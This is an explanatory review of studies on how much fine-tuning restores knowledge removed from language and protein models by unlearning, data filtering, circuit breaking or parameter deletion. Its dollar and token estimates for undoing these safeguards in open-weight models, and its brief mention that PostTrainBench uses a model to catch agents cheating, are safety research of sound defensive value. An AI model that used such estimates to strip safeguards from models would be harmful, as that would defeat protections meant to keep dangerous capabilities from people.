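Fine-tuning can eventually erase knowledge, but erasing it takes much longer than hiding it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) measured both in networks with 12.6 million parameters. Luo and colleagues trained the networks on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. A rule at the top level turns one symbol into two, rules at the next level turn each of those into two more, and so on down to a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible expansions. Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six and fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only the other three.

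The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret them when they appeared in the input. Luo and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of movement in the parameters. The change in output comes from updates that keep pushing in the same direction, so after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ (the size of each step) the parameters have moved by an amount proportional to $\eta t$. The internal representations decay through random noise in the updates, which partly cancels out and moves the parameters only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed for each is therefore

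$$t_{\text{hide}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erase}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

At a third of the learning rate, hiding a rule takes three times as many steps and erasing it takes nine times as many. A developer who stops when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers will usually stop long before the knowledge is gone.

Luo and colleagues then retrained a network on the full grammar and measured how long each level of deleted rules took to return to 90% of its normal frequency, compared with an untrained network learning the same grammar. When the fine-tuning had only hidden the rules, those at the upper three levels came back much faster than the untrained network learned them, with the greatest advantage at the top. The bottom level came back more slowly than the untrained network learned it, because an untrained network learns such simple rules almost at once, while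 retraining the fine-tuned one first had to undo the suppression. After the longest fine-tuning, only the top level still had an advantage. These timings come from a single network, and the deletion was a side effect of narrow training rather than the result of an unlearning method.

### Why these costs do not apply to filtered models

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real languages, and this time they included something close to a filtered model, a network trained only on English. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter network on mixed English and French, fine-tuned it on English alone, and measured how much bilingual training it needed to recover its French. After up to about 100 steps of English fine-tuning, French came back almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning French took nearly as long as it took the English-only network to learn it. The English-only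 network still learned French faster than an untrained one, presumably because the two languages have a lot in common.

The English-only network corresponds to a filtered model, which has related knowledge to build on but no hidden knowledge to recover. Most unlearned language models seem closer to the network after its first 100 steps of English. If a developer made a model unlearn machine learning research and then published the weights, someone might recover most of the knowledge with only a small sample of papers and a few dollars of computing. Restoring a filtered model would require supplying the missing facts, because fine-tuning on some papers would not teach it what is in the others.

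Few studies of large language models directly compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes the retrained model as the proper yardstick for unlearning but notes that retraining costs too much at modern scale. *UNO* (2025) made the comparison with small image generators. In the same number of steps, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one on photographs of faces, but less on handwritten digits. Unlearning can therefore leave a model harder to repair than if it had never seen the data, perhaps because the repair must also undo the suppression.

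The unlearning results are best treated as a lower bound on the cost of restoring knowledge to a language model. An 8-billion-parameter model can regain most of its score for about a dollar when the knowledge is still in its weights. The results give no upper limit for a filtered model, where the cost depends on how much the model has to learn for the first time.

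## Experiments that filtered language models before training

Estimates of how much text it takes to restore a model's knowledge of a filtered subject differ by a factor of about 3,000. In one experiment, a filtered model with a billion parameters matched its unfiltered counterpart after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers. In another, researchers fine-tuned filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens of biology papers and still described them as resistant. The two experiments measured different things, and the larger figure is probably the better guide to restoring knowledge of machine learning.

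### The biology filter

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a richer mix, about 30% of which was scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

Another language model extracted technical terms for the keyword list from about 15,000 papers related to biological threats, and 6,178 terms remained after a second check. The strictest version of the filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the later mix. On a labelled sample, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the later mix, which nearly halved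 the number removed there. A similar keyword list for machine learning would presumably flag many documents about statistics and ordinary programming.

The researchers tested the models on their own two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test. In one version, the model chooses among four answers, and in the other it never sees the four answers together. Guessing scores 25% on both.

| Model | Choosing among four answers | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
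|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately. They did better when they could compare the answers, perhaps because some wrong answers are easy to rule out without knowing virology.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed examples of exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so the filtered model did seem to lack the facts.

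The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full public test, which includes questions that a model can answer by elimination. On the stricter multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored only eight or nine points below the unfiltered one before fine-tuning. That version has 868 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which makes it hard to distinguish a model that has closed 80% of the gap from one that has closed all of it.

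### Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the models for two passes over 24,453 papers collected for the WMDP benchmark. Each run took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did four runs, two updating every parameter and two using LoRA. The papers included those used to write the test questions, so the training material matched the test unusually well. Someone restoring machine learning research ability would have plenty of papers but couldn't be sure they covered what the model would later need.

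For comparison, they gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking, which is further training that moves the model's representations of dangerous text away from the originals while preserving its representations of other text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards of this kind. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained no relevant biology, also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

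It is less clear how completely the filtered models recovered. O'Brien and colleagues plot scores during fine-tuning but don't report a number of tokens at which a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Their claim that filtered models resist fine-tuning rests mainly on a comparison with other safeguards, and they concede that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of such a run at about $50, but treating that as the cost of full recovery would require evidence that the filtered models had caught up by the end.

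O'Brien and colleagues say that they optimized their fine-tuning as well as they could, but that other methods might recover more. A better method would lower the cost of recovery.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

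With circuit breaking added to the filter, the model failed to answer questions on dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is less reassuring for AI research, because people would use a research agent to write code and run experiments, and it could look up methods as it worked. A filtered model trained without the LoRA paper could read it and might then apply the method without any fine-tuning.

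The experiment supports only part of that claim. Each question required one fact from one short text that the researchers had selected. A research agent must work out what to search for, and must often combine methods from many papers. A model trained without any text about LoRA might not search for a way to save memory during fine-tuning.

### Removing words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. About half of the tokens in the documents their classifier labelled medical were not medical. A document filter therefore leaves a lot of scattered medical text in the corpus and removes a lot of other text.

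They compared it with two ways of filtering single tokens. Masking leaves the medical words in a document but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each medical word with a blank marker. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each method.

At the largest size, all the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In a free-text answer about how to tell a cold from Covid, the model with the document filter wrote fluently and in the form of medical advice, but it took "cold" to mean the weather. It explained that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F and Covid when it is below 70°F.

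To measure recovery, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until their loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. For each model they used the learning rate that reached that loss in the fewest steps. They did the same with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with the document filter needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with removal needed 13 times as many.

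Recovery thus took nearly nine times as long after token removal as after document filtering. Surprisingly, the document-filtered model, which had never trained on most of the medical documents, was only 1.5 times as hard to repair as one whose medical knowledge was probably still in its weights.

### What the 7000× figure measures

Rathi and Radford also report that token removal causes a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine. This does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much computing as anything else. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

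$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computing used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

The largest filtered model has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with only about 20 million parameters, which would take one seven-thousandth as much computing to train.

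Someone restoring the knowledge does not have to repeat this inefficient training, because the filtered model already has grammar, biology and general knowledge, and fine-tuning gives it medical text directly. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30×, so by this measure token removal was more than 200 times as effective. Measured in fine-tuning tokens, the difference was ninefold. Rathi and Radford expect that putting filtered content back would be "quite expensive for an adversary", but they give no price.

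### Training against the subject during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives absolute numbers for a similar experiment. Glarou and Jaggi ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked pages, which contained 20% of all tokens. Their largest filtered model, with 1.03 billion parameters, needed 100,000 tokens of PubMed papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. That is about ten papers at 10,000 tokens each, and the computing would cost a fraction of a cent.

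Glarou and Jaggi then tried to make recovery harder. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which added about 2% to the computation. The filtered model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, 20 times as many as before, but that would still cost only about four cents. They note that every model they tested reached the unfiltered model's loss within the fine-tuning they allowed.

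The method did little harm to the model's performance on general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did. A developer who used it to withhold machine learning knowledge would have to check for similar damage to the model's programming and statistics abilities.

Glarou and Jaggi kept separate running averages in the training algorithm for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared their averages, the model had a much higher loss on medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern with RMU. The RMU model's loss started about three times as high as the token-removal model's, then fell steeply. A developer therefore cannot use a model's poor performance before fine-tuning to judge how hard it will be to restore the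 missing knowledge.

### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

Another approach is to train on the unwanted subject but confine what the model learns from it to a few known parameters, which the developer deletes before publishing the weights. One training run then produces two models, a complete one the developer can keep and a limited one to publish.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology could be removed afterwards. They reserved a small share of the parameters in each layer for biology, including 1 of 32 attention heads. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters changed. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining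 articles trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Training reserved parameters on the unwanted subject and then deleting them copes better with labelling mistakes than filtering does, which is its main advantage. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change them more than it changes the others. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish, 144 million tokens of which they left unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. A filter using the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million. This tolerance for missed labels could help with machine learning research, which is scattered across software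 manuals, forums and textbooks.

For the Wikipedia model, the researchers measured how much biology text it took for the loss on biology articles to match that of a model trained on everything. The model with deleted parameters needed 92 million tokens. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well needed 92 million. An RMU model needed 13 million. Some of the new method's resistance may come from general damage, because the model was also slightly worse at other subjects and the method slowed general learning by about 6%.

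Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. Text on virology, for example, always trains the virology module but trains the shared parameters only half the time. The developer can delete any combination of modules. In their main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens of text for each.

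They tested recovery by fine-tuning each model on about 0.5 million tokens of the missing subject. Deleting a module resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. They kept the dataset small to represent someone with limited means, and they expect more data or computing power to bring partial recovery even in filtered models. In both studies, deleting parameters came close to filtering in resisting recovery but did not clearly beat it, so a developer would choose deletion because it tolerates labelling mistakes or avoids training several models.

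### Why the estimates differ so much

The table compares the three studies that give absolute amounts of fine-tuning for filtered models.

| Study | Parameters | Unfiltered model trained on | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning text on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Educational web pages | Loss on medical papers | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia | Loss on Wikipedia biology articles | Recovered after 85 to 92 million tokens |
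| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Web pages, papers and exam-style text | Factual questions | 305 million tokens, with no stated point of recovery |

The two figures conflict partly because they measure different things. One model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, while 305 million is the number of tokens at which the other experiment stopped. The 305 million also counts each paper twice, so that experiment used only about 150 million tokens of distinct text. Even so, the largest recovery point in the table is about 900 times the smallest.

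The most likely reason is that a model can match another's loss on medical papers with less medical knowledge. Research papers contain headings, citations, statistics and stock phrases as well as facts, and predicting any of these better lowers the loss. The unfiltered model in the DETER experiment, which had trained on educational web pages, had more medical knowledge than the filtered model but no special practice with journal articles. The filtered model got that practice during fine-tuning, and could reach the same average loss by getting better at the style and vocabulary of papers, even though it had still learned fewer facts.

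The facts are unlikely to have returned, given the quantities of text involved. Glarou and Jaggi removed about four billion tokens, and ten papers cannot replace the medical knowledge in them. With the batch sizes that Rathi and Radford used, 100,000 tokens would be two or three training steps.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in their unlearning experiments by giving the original model the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model before comparing the two. If the unfiltered model had also trained on ten PubMed papers, it would probably have improved too, and the filtered model would have had to improve more to match it.

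The Wikipedia experiment comes close to such a comparison, because the unfiltered model had already trained on the kind of text used in the test. The filtered model had also trained on Wikipedia, so it could not catch up by learning how an encyclopedia article sounds. It needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, about 60% as much as the filter had removed. This experiment also measured loss, so loss does not always recover quickly, though it does when fine-tuning teaches a style that the unfiltered model has not learned.

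Style cannot explain all of the difference between 0.10 million and 85 million tokens, because Shilov and colleagues' procedure evidently used a lot of text for what it achieved. Their batches were large, with about 260,000 tokens of biology in each step, which is more text than the whole recovery used in the DETER experiment. Even their RMU model needed 13 million tokens, although other researchers have restored unlearned knowledge with a hundred examples or fewer.

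Comparing filtering with unlearning within each study removes some of these differences in procedure. On medical papers, the model with the document filter needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. On Wikipedia, the filtered models needed about 6.5 to 7 times as many. On factual questions about biology, filtering resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after training, which used circuit breaking instead of RMU. The advantage of filtering is larger on tests where style does less to make up for missing facts. These results fit the explanation well, but three studies with different models and subjects cannot prove it.

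Roland and colleagues accounted for the same problem in their experiment. They kept general research papers in the shared training data and processed them in the same way as papers on the subjects to be removed. All their models therefore learned what a paper looks like, so differences in loss had to come mainly from the subject. This setup is also the closest match to a filter for machine learning. If a developer removed machine learning papers but kept those on physics and mathematics, the model would still learn how researchers write. Ten papers would then probably not be enough even to restore its loss.

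Vocabulary can still influence scores on factual questions. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by training models on false biology. They had Claude rewrite the papers once with errors that a non-expert would not notice, and once so heavily that little of the original remained. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the language of biology to guess better. Some correct facts may also have survived, but the result suggests that not every gain on a multiple-choice test reflects restored knowledge.

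### Other explanations

Small models may recover quickly because they had little knowledge to lose. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters, even unfiltered, were too weak on medical exams to be worth testing. The unfiltered model in the DETER experiment had just over a billion parameters, so it set a low standard. But small size cannot be the main explanation, because the Wikipedia model was only a quarter as large and needed hundreds of times as much text to recover. Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are easier or harder to restore.

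The medical filter may also have missed more than the biology filter, because medicine turns up in all sorts of documents, while virology terms are easier to find with a keyword list. Glarou and Jaggi tested a stricter filter that removed individual medical tokens. Before fine-tuning, this model did much worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, so the document filter had let some medicine through. Yet it recovered after 0.23 million tokens, a little over twice as many as the document-filtered model needed. Such leaks therefore explain only a factor of about two, which is a small part of the difference.

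The learning rate could matter more. Rathi and Radford searched for the rate that restored each model fastest, and for most sizes it was between 0.0003 and 0.001. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002. Larger models generally need lower rates, so this was not necessarily a mistake, but a better rate might have restored the biology knowledge with much less text. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which stronger fine-tuning settings greatly reduced the durability that other researchers had reported. The 305 million token figure may therefore overstate how much text is needed, but this doesn't make 100,000 tokens a more believable estimate for restoring a subject's facts.

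### Which measure is closer to research ability

Factual questions are a better measure of the knowledge that AI research requires than loss on papers, because a model that predicts machine learning papers well may have learned only their style. To choose between two training methods, a model has to know what each one does, and that knowledge is spread over many papers. Restoring it would therefore probably require training on a large part of what the filter removed, as in the Wikipedia experiment, rather than on a sample of ten. If the filter had removed a billion tokens of papers, that might mean training on several hundred million tokens, which would cost less than $1,000 in computing on a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the rates calculated earlier.

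Answering questions with the source text in the prompt is closer to real research than answering from memory. On questions that included the text, the filtered biology models had lost little ability, so by this standard they needed no repair. A search tool would be a weaker substitute for training if the agent often failed to recognise that a useful method existed. None of these experiments measured how often that happens, because the researchers always chose the text for the model.

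None of the experiments asked a restored model to carry out a piece of work. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to act as assistants or agents, and most of the other models were too small to be useful in those roles. Rathi and Radford tested their models' answers to patients' questions before fine-tuning but measured recovery only by loss. They also point out that their filter looks for text about medicine, which is not always the text that makes a model good at medicine. The difference could be large for machine learning, because much of the skill probably comes from code and bug reports rather than from papers.

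## Experiments on protein and genome models, and how cost changes with model size

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published the fullest measurement of how much money restoration costs, using protein models trained without viral proteins. The most expensive recovery cost less than $80 in rented computing.

The largest of these models has 375 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the experiment also shows how the cost of recovery changes with size.

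### How the protein experiment worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by guessing letters that the training program has hidden. Each amino acid is one token. Researchers use the trained models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their widest filter removed the virus proteins and others that closely resemble them, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. Their narrowest filter removed about 0.1%.

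Filtering barely affected the retained proteins, changing loss on them by at most 0.008 nats (the unit of loss). On the withheld proteins, the widest filter raised loss by 0.006 nats in the smallest model and 0.26 nats in the largest. The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved more with size. When the filter removed only the virus proteins, increasing model size improved the filtered models' predictions of mutations in those proteins by only 36% as much as it did for the unfiltered models, compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

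Removing more data had diminishing returns. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but in the 650-million-parameter model it raised loss only 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters mostly harmed predictions for the protein families they removed and barely affected those for related families. If machine learning behaves similarly, filtering out only some of its subfields would do little to weaken a model in the others.

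### What full recovery cost

Average performance recovered within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning at every model size. Maiwald and colleagues tested the models only at intervals, so the amount of fine-tuning each model needed is given as a range, from the last test at which it had not recovered to the first at which it had. The table shows results for the widest filter. The added loss is an average over all the withheld proteins, while the other columns are for the group of proteins slowest to recover.

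| Parameters | Loss added by filtering (nats) | Fine-tuning tokens | ExaFLOPs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | under 0.14 billion | under 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 35 million | 0.02 | under 0.14 billion | under 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.26 to 0.39 billion | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1.00 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 0.92 to 1.05 billion | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
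| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Recovery slightly harmed the models' other abilities. By the time the 650-million-parameter model had caught up on virus proteins, its loss on other proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. That is a larger change than filtering had caused, but less than a tenth of the largest gaps that fine-tuning closed. The models also recovered only on average. On some of the 45 individual tests of mutation prediction, the fine-tuned models still scored up to 0.136 below their twins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

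In the medical experiments, a filtered model could match its twin's loss by learning the style of research papers. A check by Maiwald and colleagues makes a similar explanation less likely here. They gave unfiltered, filtered and recovered 3-billion-parameter models the same further training on laboratory measurements of mutations. On virus proteins held back for testing, the recovered model finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model finished 0.063 behind. The recovered model had apparently regained knowledge that the filtered model could not get from this further training.

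### Recovery from permitted data

Maiwald and colleagues also tried the further training with measurements from non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. This raised the filtered model's score on virus proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before any further training. On a separate set of tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

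The same training also improved the unfiltered model. The filtered model started about 0.116 behind it and finished 0.091 behind, so the gap shrank by only about a fifth. Most of the gain came from general practice at the task, which helped both models.

The 63% may matter more than the remaining gap to someone who wants a useful model. Similarly, fine-tuning on difficult programming and statistics tasks might bring a model trained without machine learning papers much of the way to the unfiltered model's original level, even if an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning would still be better.

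*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had left some viruses out of the training data. Fine-tuning restored part of the missing ability, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so the result does not show how close the model came to full recovery.

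### Whether larger models cost more to restore

A forum post from before the protein study, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, explains why the trend with size matters so much. Existing filters cost very little to undo on small models, so they could deter someone by price only if the cost rose steeply with size. The post expresses this as

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^k$$

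where $C_0$ is the known cost of restoring a model with $N_0$ parameters and $C$ is the cost for one with $N$. If every model needs the same number of fine-tuning tokens, $k$ is 1, because each token takes computing in proportion to the model's size. If larger models need fewer tokens, $k$ is below 1. The post's author thought this quite possible, since larger models learn more from each example and can work out more of a missing subject from related ones.

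Maiwald and colleagues had also expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Their larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they started further behind their twins and needed more tokens overall. Increasing model size 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the computing needed by a factor of 30 to 80, which puts $k$ at roughly 1.2 to 1.5.

The trend is less certain for the largest model. The number of tokens clearly rose between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion overlap. The largest model may have needed more compute only because each token did. Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each size and filter, so a second run could also give different figures.

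A larger performance gap does not always take longer to close. At 650 million parameters, the model had recovered by the first test on the group of proteins where filtering had reduced its performance most. On the group where recovery was slowest, performance had fallen much less but took about a billion tokens to restore, perhaps because those proteins were more varied. So the variety of the missing material may matter as much as the size of the gap.

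### Tokens, computing and share of pretraining

Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite trend in medicine. Their larger models needed less fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute, and Maiwald and colleagues describe their own result as contrary to this. Much of the conflict comes from how the two groups pretrained their models. For a given model, the share is fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens.

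Maiwald and colleagues used the same number of pretraining tokens at every model size, so the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining tokens rose whenever the number of fine-tuning tokens rose. Rathi and Radford used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, as did Glarou and Jaggi in the DETER experiments. In those experiments, a model with ten times the parameters has about ten times the pretraining tokens, so the ratio falls unless the model also needs about ten times as many fine-tuning tokens.

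The table compares the smallest and largest models in each study, except that the protein figures start at 150 million parameters, the smallest size with a measured lower limit. Rathi and Radford plot only the share.

| Study | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | FLOPs | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues, proteins | 150 million to 3 billion | Rose from 0.26–0.39 billion to 0.79–1.31 billion | Rose from about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to $2 \times 10^{19}$ | Rose from about 0.1% to 0.25–0.42% |
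| Rathi and Radford, medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | – | – | Fell |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, filtering only | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million | Rose from $9 \times 10^{13}$ to $6 \times 10^{14}$ | Fell from 0.006% to 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, filtering and suppression | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million | Rose from $3 \times 10^{14}$ to $1 \times 10^{16}$ | Fell from 0.017% to 0.010% |

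The last row, which covers the models that Glarou and Jaggi trained against medical text during pretraining, shows how much the choice of unit matters. The largest model needed five times as many tokens as the smallest and about 50 times as much computing, but this was a smaller share of its pretraining. These increases might have been larger if they had not used a weaker setting for the largest model. Someone paying for the restoration would care about the computing, which rose in every case with available numbers.

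If Maiwald and colleagues had pretrained their protein models on 20 tokens per parameter, and the models had needed the same amount of fine-tuning, the share would have fallen from about 9–13% at 150 million parameters to 1–2% at 3 billion. This conversion to the same terms is rough, because shorter pretraining would also have changed the gap, but it shows that the two trends in share need not conflict. Rathi and Radford's result would hold even if their largest model had needed 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as their smallest, since its pretraining used 30 times as many tokens.

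The number of tokens rose with model size for proteins but stayed almost flat for medicine when Glarou and Jaggi used filtering alone. The fall from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens is less than one training step, so it is hardly a trend. One likely reason for the flat result is that filtering did not weaken larger models more than smaller ones. It raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by between 1.24 and 1.39 nats at all four sizes.

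The other reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's measure of recovery did not track medical knowledge. They also tested their three smaller sizes on medical questions, at the point when each filtered model's loss on research papers had recovered. None of the gap on the questions had closed, and in the 521-million-parameter model it had grown from 1.37 to 1.54 nats. This is direct evidence that the quick recoveries in medicine restored the ability to predict papers without restoring the facts. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence of how much text a larger model would need to relearn a subject.

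Roland and colleagues withheld subjects closer to AI research and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, they used the same small fine-tuning dataset at every size, so they did not measure how the cost of full recovery changes with model size.

These trends may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses or from a few examples found with a search tool.

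### What the trend would mean for a large model

The estimate for a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro depends heavily on whether fine-tuning is measured in tokens or as a share of pretraining. If the model needed as many tokens as the 3-billion-parameter protein model, the computing would cost about $770 to $1,300. With $k$ at 1.5, it would cost about $3,100 to $5,200. If the fine-tuning had to be the same share of pretraining, 0.25% to 0.42%, it would take 80 to 140 billion tokens and cost roughly $80,000 to $130,000.

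The estimates based on tokens seem more plausible for knowledge, because pretraining a model on more novels and news does not give it more machine learning to relearn. Also, at 10,000 tokens per paper, 80 billion tokens would be eight million papers, so a restorer would probably have to train on the same papers repeatedly.

Longer pretraining can still make recovery more expensive, because the unfiltered twin keeps learning the subject while the filtered model mostly does not. In the 650-million-parameter protein models, the gap between the two grew from 0.058 to 0.147 nats between 25,000 and 150,000 steps of pretraining. The original models of this design trained for 500,000 steps, and full recovery after that much pretraining would probably have cost more than $79 at the largest size.

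Even a safeguard that costs as much to break as the highest of these estimates may not keep out a determined buyer for long. The forum post calculates how much breaking a safeguard must cost today for it to still cost $10,000 in three years. The figure is about $27,000 if only chips improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year, and about $700,000 if training methods improve as well, so that costs fall 4.2-fold a year. The token-based estimates are below both figures, and the share-based estimate is between the two.

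### What carries over to AI research

The protein study supports the idea that fine-tuning on a missing subject can restore knowledge of it for a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. It is stronger evidence than the medical experiments because the recovered model kept up with its twin when both received the same further training. The dollar figures are harder to transfer to text models because there is no obvious way to convert protein tokens to text tokens. A protein token is one of about 20 common amino acids, while a text token is one of tens of thousands of words and word pieces.

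The filtered models also had a fairly low standard to reach. Maiwald and colleagues note that models of this design predict virus proteins relatively poorly even without filtering. A good language model knows a great deal about machine learning, so a filtered version could be much further behind the unfiltered one, in a field where later papers often make sense only to a reader who knows the earlier ones.

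Protein models also have a much narrower job. They score sequences, and most of the tests in the study are close to their pretraining task. AI research takes many steps, so small differences in accuracy can add up. For example, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time finishes 82% of its tasks if it cannot correct mistakes, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes 36%. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the difference would usually be smaller, but a model whose prediction scores are almost restored could still be clearly worse at research.

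Finally, the withheld sequences were public and already in the form that the models learn from. The same is true of machine learning papers, so the study is a reasonable guide to restoring knowledge. It is not a guide to restoring skill, because that requires records of experiments, which somebody first has to produce.

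## Experiments that trained open models to do AI research

In the best-documented case of teaching an open-weight model to do AI research, computing and fees probably cost between $12,000 and $31,000. Nearly all of that paid for recording stronger models as they trained smaller ones. Fine-tuning the open-weight model on those recordings probably cost $1,000 or less.

### How PostTrainBench measures the skill

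The test in that experiment was PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues introduced in March 2026. As in the Gemma example, an agent has ten hours and one H100 to improve a base model (a pretrained model that has not yet learned to follow instructions) on a target test. The agent gets no code, data or settings, so it must find training data on the web, write the training program and decide when to stop. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

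Four base models and seven tests make 28 tasks. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, Python, graduate-level science, health advice, creative writing and function calling, which means writing correctly formed commands to other software. The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of test $i$ depends on how much the base models' makers improved on it with their own instruction tuning:

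$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

Tests on which even the makers gained little therefore count for more. Untrained base models score 7.5 and the official instruction-tuned versions score 51.1.

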